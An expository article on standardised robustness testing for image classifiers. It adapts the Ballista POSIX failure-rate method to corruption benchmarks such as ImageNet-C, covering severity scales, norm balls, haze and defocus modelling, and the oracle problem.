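# Standardised robustness testing for image classifiers

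## Robustness testing of ordinary software and what changes with images

Robustness testing measures how well a system copes with difficult inputs. A tester feeds the system unusual, damaged or invalid inputs, applies a fixed rule to decide which responses count as failures, and reports the share of tests the system failed. If every system is tested on the same inputs under the same rule, a buyer can rank the systems by their failure rates. Software engineers built tests of this kind for operating systems in the 1990s. Image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed set (such as "dog" or "stop sign"), need similar tests because dirty lenses, fog and compression can obscure detail. But the method that worked for operating systems relies on features of ordinary software that images lack, so testers have to rebuild most of it for image classifiers.

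### Ballista

Ballista, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, is the model to start from. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) described it in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*. Ballista tested implementations of POSIX, a standard set of operating system functions that programs call to open files, read data and so on. Many vendors sold their own implementations, often without source code or a full specification, and engineers were starting to use them in critical systems. As a warning, the paper cites the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on flight 501, where engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4 that could not handle the new flight conditions.

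For each data type that the tested functions take as an argument, the Ballista team wrote a short list of test values, based on their own experience of software defects. The integer list has 0, 1, −1, the largest integer the machine can hold, and various powers of two with their neighbours. The list for pointers, which are memory addresses, includes the null address and the address of memory that the program has already given back. The list for file descriptors, the numbers by which a program refers to its open files, includes descriptors for a file open only for reading, an empty file, and a file deleted after the program opened it. A few lines of code set up each value before the test, and a few more clean up after it.

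The lists also contain ordinary values, because an exceptional value that the system handles well can hide another that it handles badly. On several operating systems, for example, the function write() returns normally whenever the requested length is zero, whatever else is wrong with the call. A tester who tried only odd lengths like zero would never find out that a sensible length with a null address crashes the program.

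Ballista then tries every combination of test values. The function read() takes a file descriptor, a memory buffer and a length. Ballista had 13 values for the descriptor, 15 for the buffer and 16 for the length, so it ran 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests on read(), each in a fresh process. Seven functions had more than 5,000 combinations, so Ballista tested a pseudo-random sample of 5,000 for each. Where the team compared such samples with the full set, the failure rates differed by less than one percentage point.

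Finally, a robustness test needs an oracle, the rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Ballista's oracle required only that the program not crash or hang. The operating system reports whether the test program ended abnormally, and a timer catches hangs, so testers don't need to know what a call such as read() should return.

Ballista needed only 20 data types with 190 test values to test 233 POSIX functions, because many of the functions use the same types. A full run came to as many as 92,658 tests and took about three hours on a workstation. The team moved the suite to ten operating systems without changing the code.

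The oracle misses some failures. *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks* (Koopman, Sung and colleagues, 1997) grades failures on the CRASH scale, named after the initials of its five categories. A Catastrophic failure brings down the whole machine. In a Restart failure one task hangs, and in an Abort failure it ends abnormally. In a Silent failure a call reports success when it should have returned an error, and in a Hindering failure it returns the wrong error. Ballista in 1998 caught the crashes and hangs but not the Silent or Hindering failures, because detecting those takes detailed knowledge of every function under test. This gap was tolerable for operating systems, but it covers nearly the whole problem for image classifiers.

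### The normalised failure rate

Some functions have thousands of tests and others only a handful, so a raw count of failures mostly reflects the functions with many arguments. Kropp and colleagues therefore worked out the share of failed tests for each function separately and took the plain average of those shares. With N functions, where function i fails f_i of its n_i tests, the normalised failure rate is

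R = (1/N) × (f_1/n_1 + f_2/n_2 + … + f_N/n_N)

Suppose a system has two functions, one that fails 1,560 of its 3,120 tests and one that fails none of its 13. The normalised rate is 25%, the average of 50% and 0%. Pooling all 3,133 tests would give 49.8%. On Ballista's own data, pooling ranks a different operating system first. The results for the ten systems are as follows.

| System | Functions tested | Functions with no failure | Tests | Normalised failure rate |
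|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIX 4.1 | 186 | 108 (58%) | 64,009 | 9.99% |
| LynxOS 2.4.0 | 223 | 114 (51%) | 76,462 | 11.89% |
| Linux 2.0.18 | 190 | 104 (55%) | 64,513 | 12.54% |
| Irix 6.2 | 226 | 131 (58%) | 91,470 | 12.62% |
| HP-UX B.10.20 | 186 | 92 (49%) | 54,996 | 13.05% |
| SunOS 5.5 | 233 | 129 (55%) | 92,658 | 14.55% |
| Digital Unix 4.0 | 233 | 109 (47%) | 92,658 | 15.07% |
| NetBSD 1.3 | 182 | 83 (46%) | 60,627 | 16.39% |
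| FreeBSD 2.2.5 | 175 | 77 (44%) | 57,755 | 20.28% |
| QNX 4.24 | 206 | 77 (37%) | 74,893 | 22.69% |

AIX had the lowest failure rate, at 9.99%, and QNX the highest, at 22.69%. These were mature commercial and free products, yet on most of them about half the functions failed at least one test. But the rate leaves out Catastrophic failures, because a crash of the whole machine tends to destroy the test record. LynxOS, which had the second-lowest rate, was one of three systems that a single function call could crash. Vendors also supplied different numbers of functions, so the averages do not all cover the same set.

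Kropp and colleagues interpret QNX's 22.69% failure rate as the probability of failure when a function, and then one of its tests, is chosen uniformly at random. Under that distribution a null pointer turns up as often as a valid one. Real programs pass null pointers far less often, so the rate does not mean that nearly a quarter of calls on a working QNX machine fail. They state that robustness testing does not aim to predict failure rates in normal operation, and recommend the figures mainly as relative measures. They considered weighting each function by how often programs use it, but decided against it because applications differ too much.

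The failure rate measures the share of tests that fail, not the number of bugs, so one missing check for a null pointer can account for hundreds of failures. The Carnegie Mellon group defended this by arguing that buyers care how easily a failure can be triggered, even if the vendor could easily fix it. That seems right for buyers, though developers might want a count of bugs.

*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) reports that the project eventually tested 30 systems, most of which failed more than 10% of their tests, and found 57 functions that could crash an entire operating system with a single call. The same dictionary of values exposed weaknesses in system after system. Testers of image classifiers would most like to keep this ability to reuse one set of test values across systems.

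### How large the space of images is

A typical input to a classifier is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for the brightness of red, green and blue, so the image is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. In the usual 8-bit format, each number is a whole number from 0 to 255, so there are 256^150,528, or about 10^362,500, possible images. Even for grey images of 28 × 28 pixels, such as those of handwritten digits, there are about 10^1,888 possibilities. By comparison, Ballista's largest run had fewer than 10^5 tests.

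The space of possible images is finite, but researchers usually treat it as continuous. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scale each pixel value to lie between 0 and 1 and treat the image as a point in a space with one dimension per value. One step of the 8-bit scale is then 1/255, or about 0.0039. Treating the values as real numbers allows the use of calculus, which many methods of searching for failures need.

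Searching in the continuous space is convenient, but it can produce images that no 8-bit file can store, a problem that *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) examines across 35 attack methods and 20 open-source tools. For example, a pixel may end up with the value 100.4 on the 8-bit scale. Rounding gives 100, and the classifier may label the rounded image correctly again, so the failure disappears. Steps this small can matter. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a well-known classifier, mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of the pixel values, a difference of one step that nobody can see. A careful tester therefore converts every test image to whole numbers before running the classifier.

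### Which parts of Ballista break

Programmers know from long experience which integers tend to cause errors, such as zero, minus one and the largest value the machine can hold. Pixel values have no equivalent, because even the extremes, 0 for black and 255 for bright, are common in ordinary photographs. A tester can send the program a truncated file or an image with no pixels, and those are good Ballista-style tests, but they exercise the code that loads the image and reveal little about whether the classifier can recognise a dog in the rain.

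Ballista generates varied tests by combining test values for a function's separate arguments. An image classifier takes only one argument, the image. Treating each of the image's 150,528 numbers as a separate argument would give about 10^45,300 combinations, even with just two test values per number. Sampling 5,000 of them, as Ballista did for its largest functions, would not help, because almost every combination looks like television static. Static has no correct label, and a failure rate on static would not show how the classifier performs on photographs.

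The most serious loss in moving from ordinary software to image classifiers is the crash as a sign of failure. A classifier that mislabels a foggy photograph of a dog as "wolf" still runs normally, often reporting high confidence. On the CRASH scale, nearly every classifier failure is Silent.

Tests of operating systems give a fair idea of what a crash-only oracle misses. In *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*, Koopman and DeVale (2000) tested 15 operating systems and found that exceptional inputs produced no sign of an error in about 6% to 19% of tests. The 1997 study had also counted Silent failures, which meant searching the log for calls that wrongly reported success and deciding case by case what an operating system could reasonably detect. Counting them could change how the systems ranked. FTX, built for high-availability computers, looked the most robust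 of the five tested, but Koopman and colleagues noted that QNX did better if Silent failures were the main concern.

When the same group tested robots, it had to check for more than crashes. A vehicle whose software aborts will probably stop, while one that keeps running and exceeds its speed limit near people is far more dangerous. Hutchison and colleagues therefore added safety rules to the oracle, such as that the robot must not move while the emergency stop is engaged, and checked them continuously during each test. This approach works when the rules can be written without knowing the right answer in every situation. For a classifier, the equivalent rule is that the label must be correct, and checking it requires the correct label of every test image.

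Koopman's group extended robustness testing to images. *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018) added blur, haze and other common damage to photographs with labelled people in them, then ran several person detectors on the altered images. Performance collapsed under some changes that a viewer would barely notice, even though no attacker had designed them. For the worst-hit images under moderate blur and haze, keeping one detector sensitive enough to find the person meant accepting 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false alarms per image. The experiment also shows the basic change needed to adapt Ballista to images, which is to start from a real photograph that is already labelled, alter it in a controlled way, and use the old label as the expected answer.

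### Norm balls

Tests that start from a labelled photograph, called a seed image, need a limit on how far the test images may differ from it. For blur or fog, the limit is a severity, the strength setting of the effect. The other common limit is a distance, called the radius, and the set of all images within that distance of a seed image is called a norm ball. Most of the literature measures this distance in one of two ways.

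The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change in any single number. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One example is a grey image with four pixels, (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), compared with two altered versions of it.

| Image | Pixels | L-infinity distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.23, 0.50, 0.66, 0.90) | 0.04 | √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 |
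| B | (0.23, 0.53, 0.73, 0.93) | 0.03 | √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06 |

An L-infinity ball of radius 0.035 contains B but not A, while an L2 ball of radius 0.055 contains A but not B. So "a small change" has no meaning until the tester has named the measure. The two measures differ far more on a full-size image, which has 150,528 numbers. Raising every number by one 8-bit step gives an L-infinity distance of 0.0039 and an L2 distance of about 1.52, while switching a single number from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under both. Under L2, the image with one changed number is therefore closer to the seed image than one brightened too slightly for anyone to see.

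*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of local robustness, which is that a classifier assigns the same label to every image in the ball as to the seed image at its centre. That label need not be correct. A classifier that calls everything a dog meets the definition at every image and every radius, so any test based on it must also check that the label is right. The survey also reports an argument that no useful classifier can be locally robust everywhere, because some images must lie so close to the border between two labels that a tiny change to the image changes its label.

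A tester cannot check every image in a ball. In the smallest L-infinity ball that contains anything besides the seed image, each of the image's 150,528 numbers may stay the same or change by one 8-bit step up or down, which makes up to 3^150,528 images, or about 10^71,800. A tester can instead ask whether the classifier gets any image in the ball wrong (adversarial robustness) or how likely it is to stay correct on an image drawn at random from the ball (probabilistic robustness). A classifier may do badly on the worst image and very well on random ones.

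Norm balls are also a poor model of what people see. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance of this kind matches human judgement perfectly, and they use the standard ones largely because earlier work did. The mismatch is clearest for geometric changes. Shifting an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel flips every value between 0 and 1. The L-infinity distance is 1 and the L2 distance is about 388, the largest values possible, yet a person would say that nothing had changed. For rotations, shifts and weather, it makes more sense to measure the change in its own units, such as degrees or density of fog.

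### The five choices that define a suite

Designing a test suite for classifiers requires five choices. Ballista required the same five, though some took almost no effort because of the kind of software it tested.

| Choice | In Ballista | In a small classifier suite |
|---|---|---|
| Seed images | None; the value lists stood in for them | 1,000 labelled photographs |
| Perturbations | All combinations of listed values | Blur and fog, at three severities each |
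| Input model | Flat over functions, then over each function's tests | Every effect and severity equally likely |
| Oracle | No crash, no hang | The label matches the seed image's label |
| Scoring rule | Mean of the functions' failure rates | Mean of the failure rates for blur and fog |

The example suite has 1,000 × 2 × 3 = 6,000 test images, so it is no larger than the test set for two or three POSIX functions. Wang and colleagues say the field still needs agreed benchmarks and standard procedures.

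The seed images determine what the classifier has to recognise. A tester with a thousand daylight photographs cannot learn how the classifier handles night scenes by altering those photographs.

A perturbation is any change made to a seed image to produce a test image. It may be a corruption, which imitates ordinary damage, as in the public test set ImageNet-C, or it may be any change within a norm ball. Ballista's team could draw on decades of programmers' folklore about which values cause trouble, but with images someone has to decide which kinds of damage matter.

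The input model is the probability distribution from which the test inputs are drawn, and changing it alone can change how classifiers rank. Suppose classifier A fails on 10% of blurred images and 30% of foggy ones, while classifier B fails on 15% of both. If blur and fog are equally likely, A fails 20% of the time and B 15%, so B ranks higher. At a site where only one in twenty corrupted images is foggy and the rest are blurred, A's failure rate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 11% and B's is still 15%, so A ranks higher. Ballista's flat distribution was also an input model, and the warning that came with it applies to any suite that weights its corruptions equally.

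The measured robustness depends on the oracle and on which images are counted. For example, a classifier might label 80 of 100 seed images correctly. After blurring, it still labels 70 of those 80 correctly. Of the 20 it had wrong, 2 are now right, 3 have a different wrong label and 15 have the same wrong label. An oracle that compares each answer with the true label counts 28 failures in 100. One that compares it with the classifier's own answer before the blur counts 10 + 2 + 3 = 15 changes, including two improvements. Counting only the images that were originally labelled correctly gives 10 failures in 80, or 12.5%. All three figures appear under names like "robustness", but only the first includes the errors the classifier was already making on clean photographs. This problem hardly arose in Ballista, because an operating system should not crash on a valid call to begin with.

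The last component is the scoring rule, which summarises thousands of passes and failures for buyers. In 1997 Koopman and colleagues published a separate count for each category of failure rather than a single number, arguing that different customers worry about different failures. A year later the Ballista paper reported one failure rate per operating system. It excluded Catastrophic failures from the rate and marked them beside the bars of its chart, so readers could see which systems a single call had crashed. A classifier suite can similarly report the failure rate for each corruption next to the average.

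A good score on these tests still describes only one component. Kropp and colleagues warned that a larger system might catch failures that a single function lets through. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) cites evidence of the opposite problem in driver assistance, that testing the vision component apart from the moving car misses failures of the whole system.

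## Choosing the image changes and their strengths

Image damage comes in degrees, unlike Ballista's test values, which were either included or not. A lens may be slightly out of focus or so far out that nothing is recognisable, so one blurred copy of a photograph tests only one level of blur. A classifier suite therefore replaces Ballista's list of exceptional values with a list of corruptions, each a small program that takes a seed image and a severity and returns a test image. The tester has to decide which corruptions to include and how strong each should be at each severity.

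### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the starting point for many later test suites. ImageNet is a public collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. Its validation set, which developers keep out of training, supplies 50,000 seed images. Applying 15 corruptions at five severities to each image gives 15 × 5 × 50,000 = 3,750,000 test images, about 40 times as many tests as Ballista's largest run.

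| Group | Test corruptions | Extra corruption for development |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of these corruptions have a physical or technical cause. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves rapidly towards an object. An elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. Several corruptions are partly random, so each image gets a different fog pattern, for example. The published files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the "Gaussian noise" images contain a little compression damage. A tester who regenerates the images from the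 code without this compression will run a slightly different test.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask anyone who does it to say so. They want to measure how well classifiers handle corruptions they were not trained on, and a classifier trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it is. The suite includes four extra corruptions, one per group, that developers can use to check their work.

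Such a rule was less necessary for Ballista, because a vendor who adds a check for null pointers fixes the problem for every null pointer. Training on images generalises less well. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to other blurs. However, the rule allows training with uniform noise, which looks a lot like Gaussian noise, so a developer can follow the rule and probably still gain on the three noise corruptions, which make up a fifth of the suite.

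### From a severity to a parameter

A severity is a position in a short list of settings that the suite's designers chose. The Python library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, with these settings for full-size images:

| Severity | Gaussian noise: standard deviation σ | Defocus: radius r in pixels | Contrast: factor c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.30 |
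| 3 | 0.18 | 6 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 8 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 10 | 0.05 |

Write x for one of the image's numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise replaces it with

x′ = clip(x + n)

where n is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, drawn afresh for each number in the image. The clip function raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1. At severity 1 the typical change is 0.08 × 255, or about 20 steps of the 8-bit scale, and at severity 5 it is about 97 steps. At that strength, roughly 19% of mid-grey values end up fully black or fully bright.

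These changes are large compared with the norm balls in the previous section. Without clipping, the L2 distance from the seed image would be about σ × √150,528, or 31 at severity 1, compared with 1.52 for brightening the whole image by one 8-bit step.

Defocus blur imitates a lens that spreads each point of light into a disc. The code replaces each pixel p with the average of the N pixels q that lie within radius r of it:

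x′(p) = (1/N) × Σ x(q)

A disc of radius 3 covers 29 pixels and a disc of radius 10 covers 317, though the code also softens the disc's edge slightly. At severity 5, the blur spreads the light from a single white pixel on a black background over 317 pixels. Each receives less than one 8-bit step of brightness, so the point practically vanishes.

The contrast corruption pulls every number towards the image's average m for that colour:

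x′ = m + c × (x − m)

If an image's average pixel value is 0.5, a bright pixel at 0.9 and a dark one at 0.1 move to 0.66 and 0.34 at severity 1. At severity 5 they move to 0.52 and 0.48, about 10 steps apart on the 8-bit scale. The full range from 0 to 255 shrinks to about 13 steps, and rounding to whole numbers then permanently erases any finer detail.

The settings also depend on image size. For images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller, the same code adds Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.04 to 0.10, so severity 5 on a small image adds less noise than severity 2 on a large one. A report that a classifier "failed at severity 4" is therefore incomplete unless it names the version of the suite.

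### What five steps leave out

The largest gap in ImageNet-C's grid is the range of changes milder than its first severity level. The mildest contrast setting already removes 60% of the contrast, and the mildest JPEG setting has a quality of 25 out of 100, far below what most cameras and websites use. A classifier that makes errors when contrast drops by 20% could fail on ordinary hazy days, but no ImageNet-C image tests that exact condition. Some scales also run in only one direction. The brightness corruption only brightens images, by 0.1 to 0.5, so the suite has no artificially darkened photographs, although dusk is at least as common a problem for cameras as glare.

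The grid can hide a difference between two classifiers that appears only between its steps. Suppose classifier A's failure rate under Gaussian noise jumps from 20% to 80% when σ reaches 0.28, and classifier B's does so at 0.36. ImageNet-C has no setting between 0.26 (severity 4) and 0.38 (severity 5), so both classifiers fail 20% of the time at severity 4 and 80% at severity 5. They get the same result even though B tolerates nearly 30% more noise.

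NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, part of the documentation for an open-source testing toolkit, describes other shapes such a curve can take. Performance may level off once the image has lost the critical information, after which stronger settings add nothing. It may also improve before it declines. The curves of two classifiers may cross, with one classifier better under mild damage and the other under severe damage. A test that uses only widely spaced strengths can miss any of these patterns.

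A tester can add settings where the failure rate changes fastest. If the failure rate only rises with strength, repeated halving works well, and four extra settings narrow the position of a jump between 0.26 and 0.38 to an interval of 0.0075. If the rate falls and rises again, halving can miss a peak, so an evenly spaced fine grid or randomly drawn strengths are safer. Adding settings beyond severity 5 is less useful, because at some strength people can no longer recognise the object either, and a wrong label then proves little about the classifier.

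### Equal severities, unequal damage

It is tempting to read severity 3 as "medium damage" for every corruption. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, checked this by comparing damaged photographs with their originals, using three standard measures of image difference. One is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for values between 0 and 1 is

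PSNR = −10 × log₁₀(mean squared change)

in decibels. A lower PSNR means more damage, and a fall of 10 decibels means ten times the squared change. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 should give about 21.9 decibels, and they measured 22.3, because clipping removes some of the noise. Another measure, LPIPS, compares how a neural network represents the two images internally and is meant to follow human judgement more closely. There a higher number means more damage.

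| Corruption | PSNR at severities 1, 3, 5 | LPIPS at severities 1, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3, 15.8, 10.6 | 0.33, 0.51, 0.66 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6, 22.2, 20.7 | 0.28, 0.43, 0.53 |
| Contrast | 16.9, 14.4, 12.9 | 0.17, 0.34, 0.60 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1, 26.7, 24.4 | 0.22, 0.29, 0.42 |
| Elastic transformation | 14.4, 18.7, 18.2 | 0.42, 0.21, 0.40 |

At severity 3, the contrast corruption causes about 17 times as much squared change as JPEG compression. By PSNR, the strongest JPEG compression does less damage than the weakest Gaussian noise, but by LPIPS it does more, so there is no single correct way to align the severity scales. Becker and colleagues present their figures as descriptions of the images, not as predictions of how difficult the images will be to classify.

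The elastic transformation does not get steadily stronger with severity, because the code switches to a different kind of distortion after severity 2. At severities 1 and 2, it moves three anchor points by up to 10% and 20% of the image's width, which shifts the whole image with them. At severities 3 to 5, it moves them by only 2% and adds fine local distortion. The saturation corruption also switches after severity 2, from reducing the image's colour to intensifying it.

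Failure rates can also fall as severity rises. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, at low, middle and high severity. Under frosted-glass blur, the Qwen3-VL family lost 7.0 percentage points of accuracy at low severity, 5.6 at middle and 4.1 at high. All four model families lost more at low severity than at high. By comparison, the strongest JPEG compression lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by only 0.3 points. The blur results are likely due to how severity was set. Frosted-glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels and smooths the result, and the paper's parameter table lists only the smoothing width as changing between severities. If the swapping stays the same, extra smoothing would hide the jagged edges it leaves.

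Saxena and colleagues also counted how often the accuracy loss failed to grow at one or more severity steps. This happened in 30% of cases on one set of questions and 56% on the other. These shares probably overstate the problem, because many of the changes were nearly harmless and the second set had only 532 questions, so one different answer shifts accuracy by 0.19 points, enough to break the increasing order. The reversal for frosted-glass blur is much larger and recurs across the families, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

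A designer could instead set the severities so that each step produces the same failure rate in a reference classifier. This would make the corruptions equally hard for that classifier but build its weaknesses into the scale. The mean corruption error (mCE) used with ImageNet-C makes a related adjustment after testing, dividing the tested classifier's errors by a baseline classifier's. It seems better to keep the physical settings and publish them beside the severity numbers, so readers can see how much noise "severity 3" adds.

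### How recent suites choose

The list has grown since 2019, and VLM-RobustBench has 49 types of image change. It applies 42 of them at three severities. The other 7, such as flipping the image upside down or inverting its colours, are either on or off, which makes 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings. The additions include rotation, rain, blocked-out areas, changes of resolution, watermarks and text laid over the image. VLM-RobustBench also treats darker and brighter as separate changes, which closes the gap in ImageNet-C's brightness scale.

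To keep the work manageable, Saxena and colleagues sampled 20% of each of two existing question sets, 1,401 questions in total. Each model answered 133 altered versions of every question, or 186,333 altered questions, as well as the originals. ImageNet-C has only 75 settings but uses 50,000 images for each. Testing more settings can reveal unexpected weaknesses, while using more images per setting makes it easier to distinguish classifiers with similar failure rates. Saxena and colleagues also gave each question a fixed random seed, a number that makes the random parts of a corruption repeatable, so every model saw the same noise.

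Another suite, *uTHCD-C* (Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash, 2026), covers a much narrower task. It applies ten corruptions at five severities to 90,950 images of handwritten Tamil characters. Nine of the ten follow earlier suites. The tenth thins the pen strokes, because stroke width can matter in handwriting in a way it does not in photographs. It reduces each character to a skeleton one pixel wide, then thickens it with a square brush whose widths across the five severities are 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 pixels.

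The last two widths are the same, so severities 4 and 5 are identical and an average over the five severities counts that setting twice. The suite's scale corruption, which resizes an image and then restores it, has a similar flaw. The originals are 64 × 64 pixels, and the two mildest settings resize them to 128 and 64, which damages them little or not at all. Preethi and colleagues disclose both problems. A designer can catch such errors by measuring the difference between images at neighbouring severities before running any classifier.

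The three suites use the same names for quite different amounts of damage:

| Suite | Gaussian noise, in 8-bit steps | Contrast factor | JPEG quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, full-size images | 20 to 97 | 0.4 to 0.05 | 25 to 7 |
| VLM-RobustBench | 5 to 26 | 0.7 to 0.1 | 80 to 20 |
| uTHCD-C | 10 to 60 | 0.7 to 0.1 | not included |

"High" noise in VLM-RobustBench falls between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. Differences in image size also make strengths harder to compare. Preethi and colleagues apply the changes at 64 × 64 pixels and then enlarge the image to 224 × 224, so a blur radius of 1 pixel becomes 3.5 pixels in the image the classifier receives.

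None of these lists follows from a theory of what can go wrong with a camera. *CV-HAZOP* (2015) is more systematic. It adapts the hazard and operability study from safety engineering, in which engineers go through a process part by part and ask what would happen if there were more, less or none of each quantity. For light, the answers include glare, dusk and darkness. The result is a checklist of visual hazards. In a test, six programs that estimate depth from pairs of images did clearly worse than their average at places that contained hazards from the checklist.

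Another way is to start from what others have tested. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco reviewed the literature for their 2025 work on driver assistance and found 38 categories of perturbation. This is quicker, but it misses any hazard that earlier researchers overlooked.

Becker and colleagues sort corruptions by whether the damage arises in the environment, in the lens and sensor, in the camera's image processing, or in transmission. Defocus, motion and excessive noise removal all blur an image, but they have different causes and leave different patterns, so a classifier that handles one may fail on another. Their suite for object detectors, COCO-Degradation, combines 19 corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from research on image quality and 16 camera or system failures. Applying each at five severities to 5,000 photographs gives 1,475,000 test images. The camera and system failures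 include abrupt breakdowns that the usual corruptions represent poorly. A tester with a particular camera in mind would probably get the most from this scheme by going through the four stages and asking what fails at each.

### Haze, focus and distance

Most corruption programs treat a photograph as a flat sheet. Real haze thickens with distance, so a person far away fades before one nearby. A common formula for a hazy pixel is

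x′ = t × x + (1 − t) × A, with t = e^(−βd)

where A is the colour of the haze, β its density and d the distance to the object. With β = 0.03 per metre, a person 10 metres away keeps 74% of their contrast and a person 50 metres away keeps 22%. A flat filter would fade both by the same amount.

If the tester supplies no depth map, which records the distance at each pixel, the haze tool in NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations* sets every distance to 1, so the haze no longer varies with distance. If the tester supplies no haze colour either, the tool uses the image's average colour. In the formula above, A then equals m and t is the same everywhere, which gives x′ = m + t × (x − m). This is the contrast corruption of ImageNet-C, with t in place of c.

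Defocus blur also depends on distance. With a simple lens, the width of the blur is proportional to the difference between 1/d and 1/f, where d is the object's distance and f is the distance at which the lens is focused. If the lens is focused at 10 metres, an object at 10 metres is sharp, and an object at 5 metres has twice as much blur as one at 20 metres. ImageNet-C's defocus corruption applies the same blur disc to all three.

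Philip Koopman, one of Ballista's designers, helped bring distance-based image changes into robustness testing. For *Putting image manipulations in context*, the Carnegie Mellon group used stereo images, taken by two cameras side by side. Nearby objects shift more between the two views than distant ones, so a program can calculate the distance to each point. The group used these distances to simulate haze and defocus, and ran its person detectors on both the ordinary and the distance-based versions. The sudden collapses in performance occurred with both.

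The huge rise in false alarms mentioned in the previous section came from a detector called MS-CNN. A detector gives each suspected person a score between 0 and 1, and its user sets the threshold at which it raises the alarm. Suppose a person scores 0.9 in the clear image and 0.3 in the hazy one. To find that person in the haze, the user has to lower the threshold to 0.3, and many tree stumps and fence posts will then also set off the alarm. The group compared the average number of false alarms per image with the threshold at the clear-image score and at the hazy-image score. These were the worst-hit images, so the rise may be far smaller for a typical one.

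In some cases the group could predict how a detector would handle the distance-based effects without having the distances. A tester could therefore run both versions on a small set of stereo images first. If the classifiers rank in the same order under both, the flat filters may be good enough for the full suite, at least for that type of scene.

### Four ways to make a test image

Simple filters and distance-based effects start from an existing photograph. A tester can also redraw the scene with a generative model or take new photographs.

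| Source | What the tester controls | Where the label comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | Exact strength, with the same change to every seed image | The seed image | Crude physics |
| Depth-aware or 3D rendering | Strength at each distance, focus, camera movement | The seed image or the 3D scene | A depth map or 3D scene for every image |
| Generative model | Content, through a written description | The seed image, after a check | Computing time and human review |
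| New photographs | Place, time and equipment | People who label the photographs | Travel, waiting for conditions, labelling |

Filters are the obvious place to begin because they need only the photograph and run in a fraction of a second. The tester can also change a filter's severity while keeping everything else fixed, so any new failure must come from the damage to the image.

Rendering keeps most of this control if the distances are right. But most photographs come from a single camera, so a program has to estimate the distances, which can put fog in front of an object when the fog should be behind it. A scene built entirely in 3D avoids this problem because the distances and the correct label are known from the 3D model. However, its surfaces and lighting may not look like those of a real photograph, and a classifier might fail for that reason alone.

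A generative model can make changes that no filter can, such as turning a summer street into a winter one with snow on the roofs and tracks on the road. But a written description such as "heavy snow" sets the strength of the change much less precisely than a number such as σ = 0.18. The model may also change the object along with the weather, turning one breed of dog into another, so people have to check a good share of the results. Generation can also be slow, since a suite the size of ImageNet-C would take 43 days on one processor at one second per image.

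New photographs are the most convincing evidence because the fog in them is real. RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026), in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, call field data the gold standard but note that it is expensive to collect for every condition that matters. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* shows the effort involved for a single application. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre mounted stereo cameras and satellite positioning on a tractor and a pickup truck, drove them through orange and apple orchards, and labelled the people in the video.

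Field photographs also have no undamaged version for comparison. A foggy photograph differs from a clear one in traffic, season and time of day as well as fog, so testers cannot be certain that the fog caused a higher failure rate. A filter isolates the fog but may imitate it badly. The sensible approach, roughly as RichardWebster and Veenhuis propose, is to use artificial damage to find where a classifier is most fragile and spend the field budget on those conditions.

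## Checking that the correct answer survives the change

A corrupted image keeps its seed image's label. That label is still right for a slightly blurred dog, but with enough blur, a golf ball disappears into the grass around it. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that the corruptions in ImageNet-C range "from negligible to pulverizing". A tester therefore has to check that the label still applies before counting a different answer as a failure. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where nobody has written down the correct output for a newly made input.

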